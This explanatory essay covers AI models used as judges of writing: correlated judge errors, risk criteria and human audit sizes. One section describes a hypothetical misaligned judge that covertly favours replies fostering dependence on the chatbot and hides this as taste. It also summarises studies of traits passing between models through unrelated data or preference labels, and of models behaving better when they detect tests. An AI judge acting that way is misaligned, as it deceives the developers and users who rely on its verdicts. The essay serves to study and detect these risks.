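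The loss seems to have limits. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives an upper bound on it in one model of a hiring market and concludes that monoculture poses no grave risk to overall welfare in that model. Hedden and Raghavan cite a related result that total welfare is at least half of the best possible when firms can choose their own methods. These results depend on competition, in which a firm gains by finding candidates its rivals overlooked. Someone sending a condolence note has no such reason to look for a better judge.

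Sharing an AI evaluator makes its errors harder to discover. A new writer whose first stories happen to score badly may get no more readers, so nobody collects the reactions that would show the score was wrong. Hedden and Raghavan consider this difficulty in discovering errors perhaps the strongest objection to monoculture. In their simulations, several separate systems identified the better of two options more often than one shared system did.

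They suggest two remedies. The first is to merge the separate systems, which performed at least about as well as keeping them apart in their hiring simulations. This works less well if the systems share their errors, as AI judges often do. The second is to deliberately try some lower-scoring options, as large online platforms already do when they sometimes show items that they rate lower. A developer could likewise release a few low-scoring drafts and see how readers respond.

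### Verdicts as evidence of safety

The stakes rise much further when a company uses verdicts to decide whether a new model is safe to release. Deciding whether a model's replies sound frank or manipulative partly means judging their tone, and deciding whether a research report is convincing partly means judging its writing.

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute, discusses a future in which AI systems do much of the research on whether their successors are safe. It describes ten papers that each offer some evidence that the next model isn't secretly pursuing aims of its own. Treating the papers as independent makes the risk look low. If all ten rest on the same mistaken assumption, the risk is much higher, even though the uncertainty stated in each paper may be correct.

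To see how large the effect can be, suppose the new model starts with a 50% chance of being safe, and each paper doubles the odds that it is.

| How the ten papers relate | Odds that the model is safe | Chance that it is unsafe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fully independent | 1,024 to 1 | 0.1% |
| All repeat the same evidence | 2 to 1 | 33% |

If one AI judge approved all ten papers because it likes confident, well-organised prose, the truth could be close to the second row.

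Adding judges may not help much. If the errors of any two judges have a correlation of *r*, then *n* judges carry about as much information as

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent ones. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading judges were worth about two independent votes. By this formula, that implies a correlation of 0.44, and a hundred such judges would still be worth only 2.2.

Bowkis and colleagues offer some support for tolerating errors in judgments of ordinary writing. They class writing as a task that people can supervise easily, even though nobody can say exactly what makes a text good. That fits the evidence on average readers better than the evidence on editors. They contrast writing with safety research, where human judgment is systematically flawed and a mistake may come to light only after a company has released a dangerous model. Retraining on past errors can't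 undo that release, so the low-stakes argument doesn't apply there. The argument also assumes honest mistakes, because a judge that erred deliberately could put its errors wherever they did the most damage.

### Four uses and three conditions

An October 2026 proposal offers a way to decide which errors to accept. van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues (2026), in *Acceptable Misalignment*, start from the view that no system will ever match human values completely. They compare the problem to building a playground, where children will sometimes fall whatever the designer does. The risk that remains after all reasonable precautions is acceptable only if it meets three conditions:

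- It is limited. This depends on how likely and how severe the harm is, but also on how many people it could reach, how vulnerable they are, whether anyone can undo it, and whether small risks could accumulate into a serious one.
- It is justified to the people affected. This depends on who bears the risk, who had the power to accept it and who can get redress. The approval of a company or a majority isn't enough.
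- The assessment stays open to revision as new problems appear.

The proposal concerns robots that keep learning after people start using them, and it does not settle how the conditions apply to language models. But the conditions fit AI judges reasonably well, because they cover how harm accumulates over many verdicts and falls more heavily on some people, neither of which can be seen from the harm done by a single verdict.

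| Use of the judge | Limited? | Justified? | Open to revision? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Comments on a private draft | Yes, the writer can ignore them | Yes, the writer asked for them | Yes, at once |
| Tone filter in a product | Only if errors don't fall on the same people | Doubtful without notice and an appeal | Yes, if the company keeps blocked messages |
| Model leaderboard | Yes, for large gaps between models | Mostly, if the method is public | Yes, another judge can rescore the answers |
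| Reward for training | No, a small lean can reach every user | Weakly, because users didn't choose it | Slowly, and not for copies already published |

Errors in an AI evaluator's comments on a private draft are easy to tolerate. The one remaining worry is that a million writers may get the same advice and gradually write more alike, but each of them can see the advice and reject it.

A tone filter is harder to defend. Suppose one wrongly blocks 1% of polite messages on a marketplace site. If the errors are spread evenly, someone who sends 200 polite messages a year loses two. But if a tenth of the users write in a dialect that the filter tends to misread, it could wrongly block 5.5% of their messages and 0.5% of everyone else's, with the same overall rate. A dialect speaker would lose 11 messages a year, while other users would lose one. The company could make this more acceptable by telling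 senders about each block, letting them appeal, and having people read a sample of the blocked messages.

On a leaderboard, random errors do little harm if there are enough verdicts. Suppose model A deserves to beat model B in 51% of comparisons. A judge that reverses 20% of verdicts at random will still put A ahead, with 50.6%. But a judge that favours B's style enough to shift the result by two percentage points will put B ahead, with 51%. The ranking is therefore reliable only for gaps larger than the judge's likely bias. The organisers can correct the ranking by keeping the answers and having a different judge score them again, for a few dollars per 5,000 verdicts at the prices above. It is harder to undo the effects on developers who have already spent months adapting their models to the old ranking.

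Errors are least tolerable when the verdicts serve as a reward for training, even though each one may concern only the wording of a greeting. Training can strengthen a judge's bias far more than choosing the best of 16 drafts would, and the result then affects everything the model writes for everyone who uses it. Users have to live with the style that results from a risk the developer chose to take. OpenAI could withdraw its flattering update quickly because the flattery was so obvious, but a mild tendency to use stock phrases might last through several versions. If the developer has published the model's weights, nobody can recall the copies.

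Keeping the previous model available and having readers compare it with the new one would at least leave the decision open to revision. The risk to users is harder to justify. Millions of them may dislike the new style, but each loses so little in any one conversation that few will complain.

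## What if the judge has aims of its own?

Suppose the man who wants to support his bereaved colleague gets two replies from a chatbot, one suggesting that he ask a mutual friend what she would welcome and the other that he come back to the chatbot before each conversation with her. Both are sensible and well written, and the AI judge picks the second. It may have judged that reply more helpful. But if it favours such replies because it aims to make people depend on the chatbot, it is misaligned, since neither the man nor the developer chose that aim.

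The argument for tolerating errors in low-stakes verdicts assumed that the judge didn't make them deliberately. Developers can't yet guarantee that their systems behave as intended (UK AI Security Institute, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026), so they also need to know how much harm a misaligned judge could do through such verdicts.

### Little direct power, but no answer key

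A judge of style has very little direct power. It reads two texts and picks one. It can't spend money, change code or contact anyone, and the worst it can do with one verdict is give a user the less useful of two acceptable replies. If a developer has a model it doesn't fully trust, choosing between condolence notes is among the safest jobs to give it.

On the other hand, nobody can prove such a verdict wrong. If a judge marks a sum incorrectly, anyone can redo the sum, and one clear error is enough to raise suspicion. But when readers split evenly over two replies, either choice is defensible, so a deliberate bias looks like a difference of taste and shows up only across many verdicts.

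Suppose readers would choose a reply that encourages them to return to the AI half the time, and the judge chooses it 55% of the time. A developer would need about 780 human verdicts to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Collecting them is feasible only if the developer already suspects this feature. Checking a hundred features at the usual 5% threshold would produce about five false alarms. Even a confirmed five-point gap would look much like the biases toward length and formatting found in judges with no aims of their own.

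The first argument is stronger when the verdict only selects a draft that somebody will read, and the second when verdicts train later models. If, 55% of the time, a judge picks the reply that encourages users to come back, such replies gain an advantage of 0.2 points in a reward model. By the training formula given earlier, with a penalty *b* of 0.1, their share of replies would rise from 5% to about 28%.

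The effects may also extend beyond taste. In *Aesthetic Preferences Can Cause Emergent Misalignment*, Woodruff trained GPT-4.1 to express unpopular preferences in music, architecture and similar subjects. The model then gave misaligned answers 15.9% of the time on a standard set of unrelated questions. Training on popular preferences had a notably smaller effect. *Position* (2026), which calls for stronger evidence in this field, reports a rate of 5.88% after training on aesthetic preferences.

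A reader of Woodruff's post asked whether the model had become harmful or just contrarian, which is a fair objection because many unpopular opinions are harmless. These models also learned from written statements of preference, whereas a judge supplies only choices or scores. Still, the results are a reason to suspect that a judge with bad taste could damage more than a model's taste.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

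In 2025 Cloud and colleagues described a less obvious route, which they called subliminal learning. A model can acquire a trait from another model's output even when that output seems to have nothing to do with the trait. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, describe the usual experiment:

1. Researchers tell one model, the teacher, that it loves cats.
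2. The teacher continues lists of random-looking numbers.
3. The researchers discard any answer that isn't a correctly formatted list.
4. They train a second model, the student, on the remaining lists, without telling it anything about cats.
5. They ask the student about its favourite animal.

The student often names the cat as its favourite animal. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and for a few animals in Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. They also found that misaligned behaviour could pass between models in this way.

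Transfer through numbers largely required the teacher and student to share a base model. Cloud and colleagues gave a mathematical reason, which works roughly as follows. Suppose the teacher differs from the starting model by a small change *d* in its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. For some unrelated prompt, let *g* be the direction in parameter space that raises the model's output fastest. The teacher's output then differs from the starting model's by *g* · *d*. A student that starts from the same model and learns to copy the teacher moves by a multiple of (*g* · *d*)*g*. The part of that move in the direction of *d* is proportional to

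(*g* · *d*) × (*g* · *d*) = (*g* · *d*)²

This can't be negative, so a small step of copying never moves the student away from the teacher's change, whatever the prompt is about. A student with a different starting point has its own direction, *h*, and (*g* · *d*)(*h* · *d*) can be positive or negative. The effects of many prompts may then cancel out.

In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) used small Pythia and OLMo models to test how much of this shared origin is necessary. They counted the students that ended up preferring the teacher's animal more strongly than any student in a control group did. The last column shows those students' median gain in the probability of naming the animal.

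| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain, in points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia, different starting parameters and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Same OLMo model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo, different starting parameters and training text | 37% | 2.5 |
| One Pythia model and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 |

A shared origin therefore isn't necessary, but it makes transfer much stronger. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports a similar gap. After training on the same million number lists from a Qwen model with a preference for cats, a Qwen student named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers, while a Llama student did so in only a few percent.

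*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) suggests that a trait acts like a fixed shift in a model's internal activity. Applying that shift helped a model predict text from a copy of itself with the trait, but helped less reliably with text from a different model.

The effect is also fragile. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that it disappeared when they trained all of a model's parameters instead of a small add-on. It usually weakened or vanished when the standing instructions in the test differed from those in training. Tang and colleagues did get transfer when training all the parameters of a very small model, so Nief and colleagues' title goes too far. Even so, traits don't always spread when one model learns from another.

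### Can a verdict carry a trait?

A list of numbers can carry hundreds of bits, while a choice between two texts carries only one. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) tested whether one bit per choice is enough to pass on a judge's bias. A neutral student model wrote number lists, and a judge model biased towards cats, lions or pandas chose between them. Both were copies of Qwen2.5-7B. The researchers then trained one model on the judge's choices and another on the same choices reversed.

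The table shows how often the first model favoured the judge's animal more than the second did, across 50 versions of a question about favourite animals. If the choices carried no trait, the figure should be about 50%.

| How the judge chose | Cat | Lion | Panda |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| By its internal probabilities | 82% | 96% | 52% |
| In words, after instructions to love the animal | 0% | 12% | 34% |
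| In words, after training to love the animal | 0% | 58% | 70% |
| In words, after both | 2% | 84% | 62% |

In the first row, the researchers inferred the judge's choice instead of asking for a verdict. They calculated how much more likely the judge was to write each list when told to love the animal, and treated the list with the largest increase as its choice. The other rows are closer to how developers use AI judges, and their results are inconsistent. The 0% in the second row means that the models differed consistently in the wrong direction, although Magistrali and colleagues describe it as a sign of robustness. All 50 questions went to the same pair of trained models, so accidents of training could explain a lot.

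The paper also reports that a second round of training strengthened the effect, but this was true only when the models learned from the preferred lists alone. When they also learned from the rejected lists, the effect weakened for all three animals.

In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) used a common kind of reinforcement learning to train small student models. The students wrote lists of invented words or numbers, and judges that each favoured one of two animals scored the lists. Of 48 combinations of student, judge, type of list and pair of animals, two failed a preliminary check and 17 showed clear transfer of the judge's preference to the student. In two combinations, Kim and Choi removed only the difference between the two judges' scores, and the transfer disappeared, which is good evidence that the scores had carried the preference.

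The effects were small. The largest changed the likelihood of one animal's name relative to the other's by about 18%. The animals that students named shifted in only two combinations, and neither result was convincing given how many combinations the researchers tested.

Kim and Choi then tried judges that loved being rude, harsh or persuasive. By the end of training, six of twelve combinations showed a clear effect, but in two of those six the student had moved away from the judge's trait. Rudeness and harshness did show up in some students' answers about themselves, shifting their implied choices by up to one percentage point.

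The evidence that ordinary verdicts on prose can pass on hidden traits is therefore weak. Kim and Choi's scores measured how likely the judge itself was to write each list, so they didn't assess quality either. The students had fewer than two billion parameters, and nobody knows whether the effect would be larger or smaller in the models people use. The experiments show that a score can pass a trait between copies of a small model, which justifies precautions but not alarm.

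### Telling a bias from an aim

A judge can spread a trait without trying to. Kim and Choi found that judges told to hate an animal mostly had the same preferences about the size of numbers as judges told to love it. They retrained six combinations with different instructions. The trait transferred in five when the judge was told to love the animal, in three when it was told to hate it, and in two when the instructions only mentioned it. Much of the effect seems to have come from having the animal's name in the instructions.

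A biased judge responds to some feature of a text regardless of what its verdict leads to, whereas a judge that aims at a result should change its verdicts when different ones would serve that result. Checking whether verdicts change with their consequences could therefore help distinguish an aim from a bias.

| What changes | Bias | Aim |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The verdicts no longer affect any model or user | The lean stays | The lean weakens |
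| The favoured feature no longer produces the result | The judge still favours the feature | The judge favours whatever does produce it |
| The developer removes the feature from the texts | The lean disappears | The judge favours other features that serve the same result |

A judge that simply likes offers of further help should also favour them in letters from a human adviser, whereas a judge that wants people to depend on the chatbot has no reason to favour them there.

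None of these observations is decisive alone. Biases vary with context, as shown by the dialect penalties that changed direction between topics, and a judge might take more care when it believes a verdict matters. Even if the judge has no aims, a model in training may exploit a new fault in it after the developer blocks an old one, so the developer should make these comparisons on a fixed set of texts.

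The judge's explanations are limited evidence of its aims, since it can give a plausible reason that leaves out what influenced its verdict. Recent models have also become better at recognising when someone is testing them, as cheema notes in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), so good behaviour in an audit is weaker evidence than it seems.

### Limiting the damage

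Developers can limit the harm from a lean before they know whether it is a bias or an aim, for example by using a judge with a different origin from the model in training. Kim and Choi detected no transfer in any of 46 combinations when the judge came from another model family. They also found none in 16 combinations with larger judges, including some from the same family as the model in training, so transfer seems to depend on how closely the models are related rather than which company made them.

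Using a judge from a different model family does not stop it from passing on a visible bias. If the judge favours replies that encourage users to come back, it will teach any model to write them. A different family also gives less protection when the judge's written comments are used as training data, because ordinary language seems to carry traits between families more easily than numbers do. Developers can leave those comments out. Reducing the scores to a simple ranking is not a substitute, since it made no detectable difference to transfer in the two combinations Kim and Choi tried.

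Human-labelled samples help with visible leans. If people supplied half the verdicts in the earlier example and had no preference for come-back replies, the share of such replies would rise from 5% to about 13% instead of 28%. The developer should pick the sample at random so that the judge cannot influence which of its verdicts people check. People also have leans, as the thumbs-up ratings for flattering replies showed. Developers can also examine the training data directly. Hu and colleagues' method for recovering a hidden instruction from number lists identified the teacher's animal in 18 of 20 attempts.

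The strongest protection is to restrict what a verdict can trigger. A judge can safely choose which condolence note the man sees, because he reads it before sending it. Its verdict alone shouldn't block somebody's messages, certify a model as safe or start a training run. Before training on a batch of verdicts, a developer can require people to check a random sample.

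## How can an AI judge of taste be checked?

The cheapest way to check an AI judge is to compare its verdicts with those of other AI judges, but they may all make the same mistake because they learned from much the same text and went through similar training. If five models all prefer the longer of two condolence notes, for example, the shorter one may still be better. To find out, a developer needs some human verdicts, a fair way to compare them with the judge's, and a sample large enough to trust.

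### Agreement among AI judges

In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026) tested 42 AI judges on answers in Indian languages. Their clearest results come from five judges, including GPT-4 and Grok 4, on 1,182 answers about health, money and daily life. Three people rated every answer on three rubrics. The first, task quality, covers requirements that a rater can verify. The researchers class the other two, linguistic acceptability and hallucinations (invented information), as subjective. People agreed no better about hallucinations than about language, even though hallucination sounds like a factual matter.

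The table gives the average correlation between two raters' scores.

| Rubric | Two people | Two AI judges | An AI judge and a person | AI-human as a share of human-human |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Task quality | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.42 | 88% |
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.21 | 58% |
| Hallucinations | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.24 | 66% |

On the subjective rubrics, the AI judges agreed with each other about as much as people agreed with each other, but they agreed with people much less. A developer who saw only the judges' scores could easily have mistaken them for the scores of a normal panel of raters. On task quality, the judges agreed more both with each other and with people, so agreement among judges was some indication of agreement with people.

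Each figure in the table compares one rater with another. Comparing the judges with the mean of all three people would have raised the task quality figure from 0.42 to 0.52 and put the judges ahead of people, which is the averaged-reference mistake described earlier. The researchers also ran a matched comparison, holding out one person and comparing both that person and the judges with the mean of the other two. The next table converts their results to correlations. The last column is estimated from how well pairs of people agreed.

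| Rubric | One AI judge | One person | Mean of five AI judges | Mean of five people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Task quality | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.25 | 0.43 | 0.38 | 0.62 |
| Hallucinations | 0.29 | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.63 |

The average of five AI judges came fairly close to a single person on the subjective rubrics. Mukherjee and colleagues estimate that any number of similar judges would reach only about 0.40 on linguistic acceptability and 0.43 on hallucinations, though the shortfall on hallucinations is small enough to be due to chance. A developer who replaces five human raters with five AI judges loses much more than the comparison with one person suggests.

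For some health answers, the AI judges' scores followed medical completeness, while people cared more about whether the advice was affordable and reassuring. The gap between judges and people also varied by language. It was large in Bengali and almost zero in Telugu. Some of the five judges are older models, and only one rubric was verifiable, so the exact percentages may not hold elsewhere.

*Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (Nakayashiki and Watanabe, 2026) found a similar pattern when models chose the important sentences in a document. The study used 120 web documents and 2,523 sets of highlights that readers had made for their own purposes on a website one of the authors runs. Eighteen models ranked each document's sentences by importance, and the researchers kept the top fifth.

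A typical document had 70 sentences, and each reader or model contributed 14 of them. Two readers had an average of 4.1 sentences in common, but about 3.5 matches would be expected from sentence position and length alone. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5, an unusually similar pair, had 8.7 in common, with about 5.9 expected. Across all 153 pairs of models, the median agreement beyond the expected level was 2.3 times that between readers. No model agreed with readers detectably more than another reader did.

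This experiment tested which passages people select, not how they rate quality, and someone may highlight a dull sentence because they need to quote it. All the models also had the same instruction, while the readers had none. The researchers used each model's top choices but a random selection from readers who had highlighted too much. When they treated GPT-5.4 and Claude the same way as readers, the gap between the models' agreement and the readers' fell by half.

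In the study, models from 2026 agreed with readers about three times as much as models from 2024 did, which was close to the level of agreement between readers. The models' agreement with each other also roughly tripled, to more than four times the level between readers. If AI judges of writing follow the same pattern, their agreement with each other will increasingly overstate how well they match readers. The newer models were also more often large commercial ones, so their age may not be the cause of these increases.

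Pooling different tasks can hide low reliability on some of them. In a study of grading scales, Li and colleagues had six AI judges and 12 people score 150 items from six benchmarks. On a scale from 0 to 5, the reliability of the AI judges' average score was 0.94 overall, but only 0.63 on MT-Bench and 0.57 on summaries. The human panel's reliability on those two was 0.90 and 0.93. The pool included tasks such as spotting toxic text, where scores vary widely and judges agree easily. Developers therefore have to test an AI judge on the specific kind of writing it will evaluate, such as condolence notes.

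### What a panel of judges can fix

The earlier formula for how many independent judges a panel is worth can be rewritten to show how much error remains. For *n* equally erratic judges, any two of whose errors have a correlation of *c*, the variance of the mean error is

single-judge variance × (*c* + (1 − *c*)/*n*)

Adding judges shrinks only the second term. The table shows how much of a single judge's error variance remains.

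| Correlation of errors | 3 judges | 5 judges | 10 judges | Any number |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 33% | 20% | 10% | close to 0% |
| 0.2 | 47% | 36% | 28% | at least 20% |
| 0.4 | 60% | 52% | 46% | at least 40% |
| 0.6 | 73% | 68% | 64% | at least 60% |

If the errors of five judges have a pairwise correlation of 0.6, averaging their scores leaves 68% of a single judge's error variance, so the five are equivalent to about one and a half independent judges (1/0.68). The remaining error is mostly shared, such as a tendency to overrate florid prose.

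In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the errors of nine judges had an average correlation of 0.39. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates that ten open-weight judges are worth about 3.5 independent ones, even when all ten agree. Counting their votes separately can therefore make a result look stronger than it is. Ten judges gave 1,000 votes on 100 pairs of responses. A test that treated the votes as independent gave a *z* score of 2.03, just above the usual significance threshold of 1.96. Treating each pair as one observation gave 1.52, below the threshold. Changing the model family or the prompt style did not remove the judges' shared errors.

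Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Failures at Automating the Identification of Poor Quality Outputs*, found that a panel of models identified poor texts better than a single model did, and that panels of leading models matched developers' judgments better than panels of cheaper ones. But Rao and Callison-Burch tested seven sets of ratings and found no clear gain on any of them from taking the median of several judges instead of using the best one. A panel may therefore be most useful when the developer doesn't know which judge is best, and finding that out requires human verdicts.

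A developer can also use disagreement within a panel to choose which cases to send to a person, such as a pair of notes on which five judges split three to two. Pairs that get a unanimous verdict may still need a human check.

### Comparing the judge with a held-out person

The alternative annotator test, mentioned earlier, needs at least three people and about 50 to 100 texts. For each person in turn, the developer

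1. sets that person's verdicts aside
2. finds the share of texts on which the judge agrees with the remaining people at least as well as that person does
3. finds the share on which the person does at least as well as the judge
4. tests whether the judge's share is higher than the person's share minus an allowance for the cost of human work.

The AI judge passes if it wins against at least half of the human annotators, after a correction for running several tests. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* uses an allowance of 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.2 for experts.

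Suppose Anna and two colleagues judge 100 pairs of condolence notes. The AI judge matches the colleagues better than Anna does on 15 pairs, worse on 20 and equally well on 65. The judge therefore does at least as well as Anna on 80% of pairs, and she does at least as well as the judge on 85%. With an allowance of 0.2 the judge clearly wins (*t* = −2.5), but with an allowance of 0.1 it does not (*t* = −0.8). Experts get the larger allowance, so the judge can pass or fail on the same verdicts depending on whether Anna counts as an expert. This makes economic sense because experts cost more, but it is a poor choice for a developer who wants to reproduce an editor's taste. That developer should set a small allowance and collect more verdicts.

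In the original experiments, at least one of six models passed on nine of the ten datasets with some version of the instructions. No model passed on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 had earlier seemed about level with people. This result is noisy because each MT-Bench item had only about two human raters.

Results also differed between qualities of the same text. On replies offering emotional support to queer teenagers, all six models passed on sensitivity, but all failed on four of the other nine criteria. A developer should therefore run the test separately for each quality that matters.

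The later test by Omar and colleagues, which doesn't need the same people to rate every text, also works with fairly small samples. In simulations with known labels, a judge that was more accurate than the people passed 88% of the time with 100 items and 98% with 200. Less accurate judges passed less than 5% of the time. When the researchers tried the test on photographs with known labels, eight of the nine combinations of model and instructions that were at least as accurate as people passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did.

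Subjective texts can be much harder for AI judges. On a persuasion dataset, three people's verdicts had a chance-corrected agreement of 0.31. Replacing one of the three with an AI judge lowered agreement to between 0.01 and 0.18, depending on the judge, and every judge failed.

The test works only if people agree with each other to some extent. Omar and colleagues recommend an agreement of at least 0.2, because judges that answered at random began to pass when agreement fell below 0.1. To protect smaller groups, they suggest testing each group of readers separately, which requires at least three verdicts per text from each group. If the aim is to preserve disagreement, a stricter version of the test also fails a judge that makes the panel agree too much.

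A developer who tests five prompts and reports the best result gives the judge five chances to pass by luck. Choosing the prompt using one set of texts and testing the judge on another is safer.

### Correcting the AI's totals

A developer may also want to use an imperfect judge to estimate a total. Suppose an AI judge approves the tone of 80% of a chatbot's 10,000 replies. People then check 200 replies picked at random. They approve 70% of them, while the judge approved 80% of the same 200. The developer can correct the judge's total with

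judge's share of all replies − (judge's share − people's share in the sample)

which gives 80 − (80 − 70) = 70%. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) describes this method, called prediction-powered inference.

In this case the answer is the same as the people's own figure, but the AI verdicts can help by correcting for luck in choosing the sample. If the judge had approved 83% of the sample, the sample would probably have been a little better than the full set, and the correction would have lowered the estimate to 67%.

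The AI verdicts also narrow the margin of error, though not by much. Suppose the judge wrongly approves 26 of the 200 replies that people also judged, and wrongly rejects six. The 95% margin is 6.4 points with the human verdicts alone and 5.4 points with the correction. Giving the AI verdicts their best weight reduces it to 5.1 points. Getting the same margin from people alone would take about 310 verdicts, so the 10,000 AI verdicts add about as much precision as 110 more human ones.

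Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use the judge's two error rates instead of its average bias. If the judge approves a share *p* of all replies, a share *t* of the good ones and a share *f* of the bad ones, the corrected share of good replies is

(*p* − *f*) / (*t* − *f*)

In the example, *t* is 134/140, or 96%, and *f* is 26/60, or 43%. On the original 10,000 replies, this method also gives 70%. If the chatbot gets worse and the judge approves only 70% of replies next month, subtracting the same ten points would give 60%, while using *t* and *f* gives 51%.

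The estimate of 51% is right if the judge's error rates have stayed the same, even though the mix of good and bad replies has changed. That assumption is risky for taste because, if the developer has since trained the chatbot on the judge's scores, more of the bad replies may be of the kind the judge wrongly approves. Having people rate a new sample of replies each month would remove the need for this assumption. The method also assumes that people agree on which replies are good or can settle their differences.

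Lee and colleagues give an example in which about 200 human-checked texts are enough for an interval less than ten points wide. The judge approves 90% of the good texts, 30% of the bad ones and 30% of the whole set. But these rates imply that none of the texts are good, so the interval can extend only upwards from zero. If the judge approved 50% of the set, their variance formula implies that the developer would need about 900 checked texts for an interval this narrow, split equally between good and bad. Checking more bad texts than good ones, as their method would recommend here, reduces the number to about 700.

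These corrections don't change any individual verdict, so the developer learns how many replies have the wrong tone but not which of the unchecked replies do.

### How much human labelling this can save

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that the correlation *r* between the judge's verdicts and people's limits how far AI verdicts can reduce the need for human ones. However many AI verdicts are available, the developer still needs at least a fraction 1 − *r*² of the human verdicts it would need without the judge. When the two possible verdicts are equally common and the judge errs equally in both directions, *r* is twice the agreement rate minus one.

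| Agreement with a human verdict | Correlation | Largest saving in human verdicts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 54% | 0.08 | under 1% |
| 70% | 0.40 | 16% |
| 85% | 0.70 | 49% |
| 95% | 0.90 | 81% |

General AI judges agreed with trained annotators about 54% of the time on closely matched creative writing. A judge at that level can replace almost none of the human verdicts needed to estimate how often readers prefer one model's drafts. Disagreement among readers also limits how many verdicts a judge can replace. If readers split 70 to 30 on every pair, even a judge that always sides with the majority agrees with individual readers only 70% of the time, so it can replace only 16% of the verdicts.

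Dorner and colleagues also proved that a binary judge can't reduce the number of human verdicts needed by more than half when it is no more accurate than the model it evaluates. In their experiments, larger savings occurred only when leading models judged much weaker ones. "More accurate" has no clear meaning when two models differ in taste. Even so, developers should probably expect modest savings when they evaluate a new model that writes better than any available judge, as they often need to do.

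An AI judge can agree with people most of the time and still have a large bias. Dorner and colleagues calculated that a judge with 85% agreement could, at worst, overstate one model's score by 15 points and understate another's by 15. Its ranking of the two would be certain to be right only if their true scores were more than 30 points apart. That is an extreme case, but leading models often differ by just a few points.

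Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, recommends having the AI rate everything and collecting more human ratings where the AI predicts them poorly. If a judge predicts readers' opinions well for business emails but badly for condolence notes, people should rate more of the notes. The developer then has to weight the results so that the notes don't count for too much in the total.

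### How many human verdicts does an audit need?

To estimate how often readers disagree with a judge, a developer can use the standard sample-size formula. For an expected disagreement rate *p* and a 95% margin of error *e*, the number of verdicts is

1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *e*²

With a rate of 20% and a margin of four percentage points, this comes to about 384 verdicts. One person spending a minute on each could finish in six and a half hours, but using only one person would be a mistake.

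The sample is much less informative about small groups. If 5% of readers speak a particular dialect, they supply only about 19 of the 384 verdicts, and the margin for that group is about 18 points. The judge could disagree with them 35% of the time without the audit clearly showing a problem.

| How the developer samples | Verdicts from the group | Total verdicts | Margin for the group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
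| One random sample of all readers | 19 | 384 | 18 points |
| A larger random sample of all readers | 384 | about 7,700 | 4 points |
| Separate samples of the group and of everyone else | 384 | 768 | 4 points |

Sampling a group separately takes by far the least effort of any way to learn something useful about it. The developer has to decide in advance which groups to sample. For a personalised judge, the verdicts used to check it have to come from the person it serves.

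Rare verdicts also need their own sample. If a tone filter blocks 1% of messages, a random sample of 384 will include only about four blocked ones, so the developer should draw a separate sample of blocked messages to find out how many were harmless. The developer should also sample rejected drafts, which users never see.

The formula assumes that the verdicts are independent. If 20 people give all 384 verdicts, each gives about 19, and one person's unusual taste affects all 19. If disagreements involving the same person have a correlation of 0.1, the sample is equivalent to about 137 independent verdicts, and the margin of error grows from four points to nearly seven. Using more readers, with fewer verdicts from each, would solve this.

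The developer also needs at least two people to judge some of the same texts, to check whether the AI judge disagrees with people more often than they disagree with each other. The audit texts should resemble those the AI usually judges, since a model may behave differently if it detects that it is being tested.

Tracking a judge over time takes still larger samples. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in disagreement from 20% to 25% between two audits, the developer needs about 1,100 verdicts in each. The developer can detect a change in the judge itself with less work by having it reassess the same texts, because people don't have to repeat their verdicts. But this can't detect a decline caused by new kinds of text, so some of the human verdicts in each audit should be on recent texts.
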